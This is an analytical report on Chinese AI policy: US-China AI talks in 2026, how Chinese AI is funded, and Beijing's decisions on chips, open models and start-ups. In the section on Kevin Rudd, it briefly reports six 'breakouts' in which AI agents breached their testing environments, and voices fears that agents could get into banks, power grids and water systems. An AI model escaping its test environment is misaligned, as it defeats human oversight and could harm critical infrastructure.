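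The next round went a little further. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Both sides kept chip controls out of those talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, as Xi began his talks at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi publicly urged safeguards the same day (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

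At the summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the White House's name for the dialogue is not evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence.

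Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

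Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Their governments described the result differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither agreement, only Xi's appeal for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also doesn't mention a formal session of the dialogue promised for that month.

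If Bessent's description is accurate, the military understanding goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi can return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Xi asked for more caution than Trump did in both September and November. That could mean China isn't racing, but it could also mean China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down. Some people in China did see the talks as part of the rivalry. Asia Times (2026) reported that when Washington proposed them in July, Chinese state media and commentators took the proposal as a sign that the Americans feared losing the AI race. Beijing has also given up almost nothing in the talks so far, since an alert channel does not delay any Chinese model.

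China's rules for its own companies are better evidence, because they impose delays. Developers must register models with the authorities in advance. In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview with Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, the host described China's testing requirements for consumer products as stricter than any in American law. National standards also covered catastrophic risks, including loss of control. A government in a desperate race would probably have waived some of these rules. But the Party also uses advance approval to censor chatbots, so it may accept the delays to keep political control and worry much less about extinction.

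### Rudd on the fear of losing control

Kevin Rudd's remarks about how China sees the danger of AI changed in tone within weeks. In his August 2026 lecture he contrasted Chinese enthusiasm for AI with Western worry about it. In September, soon after visiting Beijing, he told the National Press Club in Canberra that recent events had "seized both capitals by the throat" (Rintoul, *Former PM Kevin Rudd says Australia has shaken off ‘lucky country’ status*). He was referring to "breakouts" by AI models in both countries. Rintoul mentioned six cases in which AI agents had breached their testing environments. Rudd called the May agreement to work on guardrails "a significant breakthrough" but warned that nothing was guaranteed.

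The two remarks are compatible. In August Rudd was discussing AI as a remedy for slow growth, and in September he was discussing AI agents that might get into banks, power grids and water systems. The Party can badly want AI for growth and still fear such agents. Still, Rudd named no Chinese official who had told him of such alarm. The September summit produced a dialogue and an alert channel, much less than the guardrails he had hoped for.

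If Rudd is right about Beijing's alarm, China has a reason for caution that is neither economic nor strategic. A leader who puts the Party's survival first, as Rudd thinks Xi does, should be especially wary of a machine that nobody can control, even one built in China. He might want Chinese laboratories to stay close behind the Americans without taking the risk of building superintelligence first. Outsiders could be more confident of this if Beijing offered to limit its largest training runs and give Washington a way to check.

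## Who pays for Chinese AI, and whose aims does the money serve?

Companies pay for most Chinese AI, and a few large internet firms account for much of that spending. The state adds money through investment funds, banks and local subsidies. Who pays, and on what terms, is better evidence of motive than the totals, which can't establish one on their own.

### What the companies spend

Alibaba's capital spending (on lasting assets such as chips, servers and buildings) rose 60 percent from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in July to September 2026, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan. 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026) puts Alibaba's and Tencent's combined spending at 131.9 billion yuan, which implies about 81 billion for Tencent. Tencent made unusually large advance payments under long-term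 contracts and expects payments to stay near their peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is not publicly traded, so its spending is harder to establish. It was considering spending up to $70 billion for 2026 and perhaps $100 billion for 2027, according to media reports collected by 丁 (2026) in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. Its net profit for the first half of 2026 fell slightly to $20 billion, although revenue rose by about 30 percent (The Information, *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*).

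American companies spend several times as much, but estimates of the Chinese total vary widely. The table compares a forecast by the rating agency Moody's, reported by Caixin Global (2026), with three other estimates. The investment firm Capital Group's figures come from Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Goldman Sachs made its forecast in late 2025, and Aberdeen Investments' *Who’s winning the AI race?* gives a total for several years.

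| Estimate | Period | Chinese companies | American companies | American spending as a multiple of Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 2026 | $140–165 billion | over $785 billion | about 5 to 6 |
| Capital Group | 2026 | $118 billion | $791 billion | 6.7 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | over $70 billion | – | about 5 to 7 |
| Aberdeen | since 2022 | $67 billion | over $865 billion | about 13 |

ByteDance alone may now spend about as much as Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet firms to spend together. Aberdeen's figure for several years is about the same as Moody's figure for 2025 alone. Aberdeen warns that such totals may be too low, because state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms also build data centres in China.

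The spending gap also exaggerates the gap in what the two countries have built. At the end of 2025 the United States had 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China had 28, according to International Energy Agency figures in Caixin Global's report. Land and construction cost less in China. But the capacity figures include data centres that do no AI work, and a Chinese gigawatt probably supports less AI computing because most Chinese chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

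### What the state adds

The largest dedicated central fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (known as the Big Fund), is for chips. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Observers saw the third round as part of a push for self-sufficiency in chips, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). A separate National AI Fund has 60 billion yuan to invest over 13 years, mostly in young companies (TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift*). Part of that money came from the Big Fund's third round, so the two totals overlap.

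State banks lend on a larger scale, but rarely for AI alone. Bank of China has pledged 1 trillion yuan over five years to support AI companies, according to ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race*. At the end of 2024, small technology firms of all kinds owed Chinese lenders 3.27 trillion yuan, 21 percent more than a year earlier (China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*). In 2025 three policy banks, which lend for purposes the government sets, provided another 500 billion yuan for emerging industries such as AI. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the government hoped the money would cushion the economy against American tariffs. Officials allocated all of it within two months to more than 2,300 projects, including some in urban renewal, according to China Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects* (2025).

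Local governments also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power. According to MERICS, one organisation can receive between 1 million and 10 million yuan a year, depending on the place. That can keep a start-up going, but Alibaba's capital spending in one quarter would pay for about 5,000 of the largest vouchers.

The most impressive official figures are mostly forecasts of what others will invest. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years on data centres, with state telecoms companies running most of them. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had projected the same sum in January 2025. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported that in July 2026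 the state planning agency gave a figure of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks by 2030, but said the work would rely mainly on investment by companies. That is about $118 billion a year, and much of it is probably the same money Alibaba and its rivals already report.

Private venture capital is much scarcer in China than in the United States. Bamboo Works found that three American companies had together raised more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups over the same period, though its two data sets use different methods. Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors have largely withdrawn from Chinese start-ups, and that state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of the new money going into Chinese venture funds in 2024. The state could fill this gap for economic reasons alone. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) argued that because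 China lacks an exuberant stock market like America's, it should pay for AI infrastructure with state finance and bank credit, even if officials waste some of the money.

### How a guidance fund works

Much of the state's venture money passes through guidance funds, which are also meant to draw in other investors. The number of funds grew from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 by 2024, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) for the American research organisation RAND. Backers had committed more than 13 trillion yuan to them by 2025 but had invested only about half of it. Wang, who interviewed investors in China, puts commitments at 7.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2024.

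The national venture capital fund launched in 2025 shows how the money travels:

1. The central government puts in 100 billion yuan and sets the mandate. The science ministry described the fund as support for technological self-reliance and said it would back young "hard-tech" companies (Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026)).
2. The national fund puts money into three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong.
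3. The regional funds put money into smaller funds, which private managers usually run. Local governments, state companies and private investors add their own, with a target of 1 trillion yuan in all.
4. The managers choose companies. They look for businesses that match official phrases such as "strategic emerging industries", and state investors sometimes veto their choices.
5. The company accepts conditions. Local officials often require it to invest in their area, and most Chinese venture contracts oblige a company to buy back the investor's shares if it misses a target.

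Money meant to be invested for 15 or 20 years at the top level of a fund can be due back within three to five years once it reaches a company. Wang attributes this partly to local officials, who change posts every three to five years and need results before they move.

The mandates reflect several purposes. Self-reliance is a strategic aim, but the requirements to invest locally serve a different one. A fund meant only to strengthen China against the United States would back the country's best chip designer. A city fund that must invest locally may back a mediocre one nearby, which makes sense if the city wants jobs and tax revenue. DiPippo and colleagues found that such rules had led poorer regions to duplicate one another's projects. Under new rules in 2025, officials were to judge funds more by policy results and tolerate ordinary losses. This makes profit less important, but it doesn't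 show which policy the losses are meant to serve.

### Government and private investors compared

Three of the economists who studied police purchases of facial recognition have also compared government and private investors in AI. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the holdings of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds to the companies they ultimately funded. Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. That is slightly more than Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend in 2026 alone.

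Government and private funds invested in similar sectors. AI received 23 percent of government funds' investment and 21 percent of private funds', and four of their five largest sectors were the same. But private funds clustered in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds were spread more evenly and were relatively strong in poorer ones. Government funds also chose companies with weaker records. At the time of investment, companies backed by private funds had already produced about three times as much software as those backed by government funds.

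Companies with government backing increased their software output by around 500 percent between the investment and the end of 2023. Their output grew faster than that of privately backed companies, but from a lower base, and they still produced less in total. When a company received both government and private money, the government invested first about 71 percent of the time. Private investors were more likely to follow when officials had picked the company directly than when the government money had come through another fund. They may have learned something about the company from the officials' choice, or only that it had state support.

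These results are evidence against the idea that government funds mostly waste their money, although the data may over-represent successful deals, and the economists could not say whether the returns justified the cost. The results are weaker evidence about motive. Government funds' portfolios resemble private ones, which might suggest that they had no special strategic purpose, but private investors may have been copying the state's priorities. The categories are also too broad to separate a chip for a washing machine from a chip for a missile. The spread into poorer provinces fits a wish for regional growth better than a contest with the United States.

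*Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), RAND's study of industrial policy for AI, also found a mixture. It concluded that innovation at private companies drives most of the industry's growth, while the state supports research, talent and applications and makes computing cheaper. It also found waste, including poor allocation of AI chips. In *China's AI industrial policy* (2025), a summary of the findings, lead author Kyle Chan wrote that policymakers want AI to raise productivity across the economy and are building Chinese alternatives at every level largely to withstand American sanctions.

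In their later study of industrial policy as a whole, DiPippo and colleagues put more weight on security. They concluded that under Xi the priorities had moved from growth and catching up to national security, self-reliance and technological leadership. But their evidence includes many policy documents, and officials can change a plan's wording faster than they change what they fund.

### Profit, promotion and the Party's vocabulary

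Alibaba explains its spending in commercial terms. 饶 reported that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects to recover investment in AI computing within three years and has set a 2030 goal of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers, at a 20 percent margin. He may be too optimistic, since the division that builds Alibaba's models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion in the latest quarter. But American companies have made similar promises to investors, so the Party's aims aren't needed to explain his. ByteDance's recent $29.6 billion loan, which Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated, is also weak evidence of the Politburo's intentions. Banks offered more than ByteDance had first asked for because they expected to be repaid with interest.

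A mayor who builds a computing centre to win promotion would have built a solar panel factory if the leadership had asked for solar panels. Companies, like ministries, describe their projects in the terms the leadership favours. DiPippo and colleagues note that firms have an incentive to signal alignment with the Party's priorities to gain resources. Counting how often funding proposals mention security therefore partly measures what applicants think will get them money.

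### What the Party can stop

The Party sets many of the incentives for companies and mayors, including which results earn officials a promotion, so their behaviour isn't independent of its aims. State bodies hold "golden shares" in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, stakes of 1 or 2 percent that can carry a board seat and a veto, according to DiPippo and colleagues. The crackdown on technology firms that began in 2020 showed executives that the leaders would act against a business they disliked. Private companies that have spent heavily on AI for years have therefore done so with the leadership's consent.

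The leaders' consent is weak evidence of their aims, though, because they would let Alibaba build data centres whether they wanted growth or power. Spending that companies would not have chosen for profit alone is better evidence. In 2026 ByteDance shifted more of its budget to Chinese chips, partly to heed Beijing's call, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). ByteDance also wanted to reduce its own geopolitical risk, so even that choice was not purely political. American policy also affects the totals. In November Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term investment plans after changes in the rules on computing power in several regions, so a fall in Chinese spending next year would not necessarily mean that the Party had lost interest.

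The central government's spending choices are the best financial evidence of its aims. The latest round of the Big Fund is nearly six times the size of the National AI Fund, and MERICS found in 2025 that direct state support was concentrated on chips and basic software, with much less for models and applications. Private companies were already paying for models, while the state spent most in areas that American controls had harmed. That points to a strategic motive in chips, although a chip factory costs far more than an AI start-up, and the leaders may also hope that the industry will eventually make money. Elsewhere the stated aims are mostly economic. The planning agency presented the 4 trillion yuan for computing networks as part of a programme to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, which also included water mains and logistics.

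The PLA's published AI contracts are worth perhaps $365 million a year, about what Alibaba spends in five days, but they understate the military's use of AI. Rudd's complaint about subsidies fits the evidence that the state distorts the market, though subsidies can serve either growth or power. China's leaders have mostly been able to pay for both, so the spending doesn't show which they would give up first.

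## What has Beijing chosen when its aims conflicted?

In several decisions about companies, chips and AI models, China's leaders have accepted harm, or the risk of harm, to one aim in order to pursue another.

### The technology crackdown

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators for holding back innovation. Ten days later they halted the listing of Ant Group, his payments and lending company, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have been the largest share sale in history. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. In July they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, days after it had listed in New York, and the government barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects.

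During the crackdown, Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and one tutoring company dismissed 60,000 people. The leaders began to relent in March 2022, when a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He told regulators to finish their work on internet platforms soon. Shanghai went into lockdown that spring, and the economy grew by only about 3 percent in 2022, against a target of around 5.5 percent. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan and said they had dealt with most of the problems.

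Leaders who put growth first would not have started this campaign, though they might well have ended it when Beijing did. The Party-rule account better explains why it began. Ma had challenged officials in public, and Rudd thinks Xi feared that men like Ma would come to dominate Chinese politics. The military account can explain part of the pattern, because regulators hit payments, shopping and games much harder than chipmaking, which gave engineers and investors a reason to move into hardware. But Alibaba was one of the country's main AI developers, and weakening it did nothing to help the armed forces or make foreigners depend on Chinese technology.

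Regulators had ordinary reasons to act as well. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. American and European authorities were also pursuing large technology companies at the time. These reasons explain the new lending rules fairly well, but not why officials waited until two days before the listing to stop it.

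The timing suggests that the leaders weighed control against growth differently as the economy changed. When they expanded the campaign in 2021, output was growing by more than 8 percent as China recovered from the pandemic, and they could expect the economy to withstand the damage. They began to ease the campaign when growth faltered, months before the United States restricted AI chips and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so rivalry over AI can't explain the initial easing.

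The Party kept supervising AI. In his October 2026 interview for the Hoover Institution, Martin Chorzempa traced Beijing's approach to AI partly to the boom and crackdown in financial technology. He cited registration rules, censorship requirements and behind-the-scenes supervision of AI laboratories. Officials who watch a company from the start are less likely to need a campaign against it later, so the Party may have found an easier way to keep control.

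### Refusing American chips

Washington's first broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China took effect on 7 October 2022. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the limits. That year Beijing told its largest AI companies not to buy from Nvidia. In December 2025 Donald Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

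Suppliers applied to sell China 3.4 million chips. By May the department had approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD, according to records released by a congressional committee and described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark these sales "Approved, not shipped". Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that Beijing was deliberately holding back Chinese buyers.

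If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have supplied roughly 879 exaflops of computing power, two fifths of the 2,185 exaflops that Chinese officials reported for the whole country in June 2026. An H200 performs about one quadrillion calculations a second at a precision common in AI training, so a thousand of them provide one exaflop. Chinese companies might not have bought all the approved chips, or found the electricity to run them, but that was a lot of computing power to turn down for a country whose laboratories are short of chips.

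In July Beijing eased its restrictions on Nvidia chips. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That was less than half of what Chinese companies had requested, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). Each company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. Analysts told Feng that the government wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up.

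Few chips arrived at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in mid-July that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of those chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

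Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 of them, about a tenth of the number Washington had approved.

The halt in November is weaker evidence about Beijing than the earlier ban, because Nvidia was under pressure at home. It had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to depend less on Chinese customers (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Members of Congress also objected to sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

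### What the refusal cost, and why Beijing accepted it

A government that wanted the most growth in the next few years would have let companies buy Nvidia chips freely, since AI Plus needs computing power in every industry. The military account fits either choice. Leaders preparing for a war soon would have wanted as many Nvidia chips as possible, while those preparing for a longer contest might accept weaker chips now in return for a secure supply. The dependence account also predicts that Beijing would protect Huawei, which would have to supply the chips for export. The Party-rule account is less relevant, unless the leaders feared that foreign hardware could be used to spy on them.

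The best economic explanation is that Beijing is protecting a young industry, as it may be doing with the electricity subsidies for Chinese chips. An end date for this protection would help distinguish that motive from fear of an embargo, but Beijing has not given one.

Beijing may also have distrusted the offer. Washington required independent testing of the chips in the United States before export, and Chinese officials were worried about cybersecurity. The Lowy Institute noted that in March 2026 a House committee passed a bill that would require advanced chips to carry mechanisms for verifying their location. In May the Commerce Department moved to stop sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that Washington might soon block the sales it was now allowing. They might also have hoped that refusing the H200 would persuade Washington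 to lift its ban on Nvidia's best chips.

The July compromise suggests that Beijing was willing to slow its leading laboratories for the sake of self-reliance, but not to leave them without any new American chips.

### An old aim with a higher price

China sought self-reliance in technology long before the 2022 limits. In 2006, under Hu Jintao, the State Council adopted a 15-year science plan that aimed to cut China's dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent or less by 2020. Made in China 2025, which Rudd cites as evidence that Xi's ambition predated the limits, set a target of making 70 percent of core components and basic materials at home by 2025. In April 2016, Xi called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger.

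American restrictions also began before 2022. In 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and a year later China unveiled a faster one built with Chinese processors. In 2018 an American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE brought it close to collapse, and in 2019 Washington restricted sales to Huawei. So plans from before 2022 do not prove that China would have wanted self-reliance if there had been no foreign controls. The 2006 plan comes closest because it predates all three disputes, though Western governments were already limiting military sales to China.

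Before the US export controls of 2022, Beijing subsidized efforts at self-reliance while Alibaba and Tencent bought American chips. After the controls, it began asking companies to go without chips they wanted. Beijing already wanted self-reliance, but the controls seem to have made it willing to give up much more to achieve it.

If China sought self-reliance only because of American pressure, Chinese buyers should have returned to American chips when the pressure eased. But after Washington offered to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing kept most buyers away for about seven months. The offer was an imperfect test, because it excluded Nvidia's best chips and Washington could withdraw it at any time. A lasting treaty on chip sales would be a better test, but neither government has proposed one.

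Self-reliance is a strategic aim even when it is purely defensive. It also creates jobs and gives Chinese firms profits that would otherwise go to Nvidia. Those benefits alone would justify building up Chinese chipmakers, but they are a weak reason to keep scarce chips from laboratories that could have used them.

### Limits on open models

In June and July 2026 China's commerce ministry met leading AI companies to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Reuters reported the meetings in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. The officials discussed both open and closed models, including some not yet released. They also considered making theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and limiting who could fund AI start-ups. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed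 sorting models into tiers, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a ban on public release for the most sensitive models.

Xi then praised open source in Shanghai on 17 July. Some observers took his speech as a final decision in favour of openness. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, pointed out that Xi's next point was about security and control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traced the pairing to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. He thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

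On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted technology exports. The announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), gave the public until 15 November to comment and required exporters to start registering at once. The technologies to be banned outright include AI that writes and alters malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

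The draft treats the main ways of selling AI abroad differently. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained the rules in published answers to reporters:

- **Online services.** A foreign bank that uses a Chinese model through a website, an app or a direct software connection needs no export licence, even if the model itself is on the restricted list.
- **Local installation.** If a Chinese company installs a restricted model on the bank's own servers, it needs a licence.
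- **Open release.** A developer that publishes its technology gets a licence automatically and almost at once. The controls do not apply to anything already public.

The ministry also promised to make exports easier when they are for cooperation among members of WAICO, the organisation China founded in Shanghai. This promise gives other governments a modest reason to join.

The draft gives some support to the suspicion that Beijing is planning for foreign dependence, because it makes online services, which Beijing could order a company to cut off, easier to sell than models installed on a customer's own machines. But a government worried about theft would make the same distinction, because a company that installs a model on foreign servers risks losing its technology. The automatic licence for open release counts against a plan for dependence, since it lets foreigners keep copies that Beijing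 can't switch off.

The draft has done China little harm so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Registration therefore took them six days at most. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply, but was not doing so.

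The growth account predicts that Chinese companies will keep publishing their models, which helps them win customers, while the military account predicts that Beijing will withhold the best ones. Beijing has taken the power to withhold models, but publication has mostly continued. Fear of American AI may explain the rules better than either account. The ministry's meetings began around the time Washington restricted Anthropic's most advanced models. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the United States might use one of those models, Mythos, against China. Bans on exporting cyberattack tools are consistent with that worry.

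In DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS offered two other possible reasons for the discussion of export controls: concern that models might behave unpredictably, or a growing preoccupation with losing technology. The draft fits both, because an official who wants to keep dangerous code under human control would ban some of the same exports as one who wants to keep trade secrets in China.

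### A start-up that Meta could not keep

Beijing has been less hesitant to stop foreigners from buying whole companies. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that had moved abroad. According to the same Reuters report in The Straits Times, the authorities also began investigating other start-ups that had left, and in early June they tightened control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

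The order put a sale worth billions at risk for the founders and their backers, and it could do China more harm in the long run. Foreign investors had already largely withdrawn from Chinese start-ups, and those who remain now have less hope of selling to an American company. Ambitious founders may start abroad, before building anything that Beijing could claim. A government interested mainly in growth would worry about this, though it might still block a sale to keep engineers at home.

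The growth account therefore explains the order poorly, while the military and Party-rule accounts both predict it. The order shows that Beijing ranked control over this technology above the foreign money on offer. But it is not evidence of unusual ambition, because the United States and many other governments also block foreign takeovers they consider risky.

### Brakes on the boom

Xi has also tried to slow parts of the AI boom at home. In July 2025 he asked a conference on cities whether every province needed to develop the same industries, naming AI, computing power and electric vehicles. On 20 January 2026 he told senior officials that they "must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). In the same speech he called for a "whole-of-nation" effort to overcome bottlenecks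 in Chinese technology.

These instructions are compatible because Xi wants every province to use AI, but doesn't want each to build its own AI industry and fill it with idle data centres. Curbing waste serves growth and military strength equally well, since both need the chips and the capital. The warning therefore does little to show whether the AI drive is mainly economic or mainly strategic. It has a political drawback, because mayors lose projects that might have won them promotion. Officials also have a financial reason for it, as local governments are already heavily in debt.

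Beijing should face a harder choice between adopting AI and protecting jobs. In its AI Plus directive of August 2025, the State Council told officials to assess AI's risk to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create work. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had acted illegally by dismissing a worker because AI had taken over his job. Employers could take this as a warning that they can't simply pass the costs of automation on to their staff.

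So far these measures make dismissal more expensive but do not slow adoption. An employer can still buy the software, retrain the worker and leave the post empty when the worker retires. The leaders have kept the targets for spreading AI and extended the programme to 2030. If the Party's survival always came first and the leaders thought unemployment was the main threat to it, they would probably have done more by now. They may expect AI to create enough new jobs, or think that an ageing country will soon need the machines. AI also has not yet caused mass unemployment on a scale that would test them.

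### Where the accounts succeed and fail

The table compares what each account would most naturally have led an observer to expect with what happened.

| Decision | Growth | Military power | Foreign dependence | Party rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology crackdown, 2020–22 | Avoid it | Push talent into hardware | Avoid weakening exporters | Discipline powerful owners | Harsh penalties, mainly for consumer internet firms |
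| Reversal from 2022 | Relax as growth falls | No clear prediction | Relax | Relax only if control is safe | Relaxed, but with close supervision |
| Nvidia's H200, 2026 | Buy freely | Buy now, or protect Chinese chips | Protect Chinese chips | No clear prediction | A ban, then rationed purchases |
| Open models, 2026 | Keep publishing | Withhold the best | Favour services Beijing can cut off | Control releases | Draft controls, with automatic licences for open release |
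| Sale of Manus, 2026 | Probably allow it | Block it | Block it | Block it | Blocked |
| Waste and jobs, 2025–26 | Curb waste, automate quickly | Curb waste, concentrate resources | No clear prediction | Protect jobs | Warnings about waste, mild protection for jobs |

The growth account makes the clearest predictions, but it fails on three of the six decisions: the crackdown, the chips and Manus. It does best on the 2022 reversal, when the leaders gave up part of their campaign because the economy needed relief. The military account rarely fails outright, partly because it fits both buying American chips and refusing them.

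The Party-rule account explains the crackdown best but the chip decisions less well. The dependence account correctly predicts protection for Chinese chipmakers, but so does a fear of embargoes, and the permissive licences for open models count against it. A wish to keep the United States from gaining leverage over China explains the decisions on chips and Manus more directly than any of the four accounts.

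China's leaders were most willing to sacrifice growth when the economy was strong or when a few companies bore most of the cost. They eased the technology crackdown when growth slumped, and they let in some American chips when a chip shortage began to hold back their best laboratories. They have not yet had to decide whether to pursue self-reliance if it would noticeably reduce most Chinese households' incomes.
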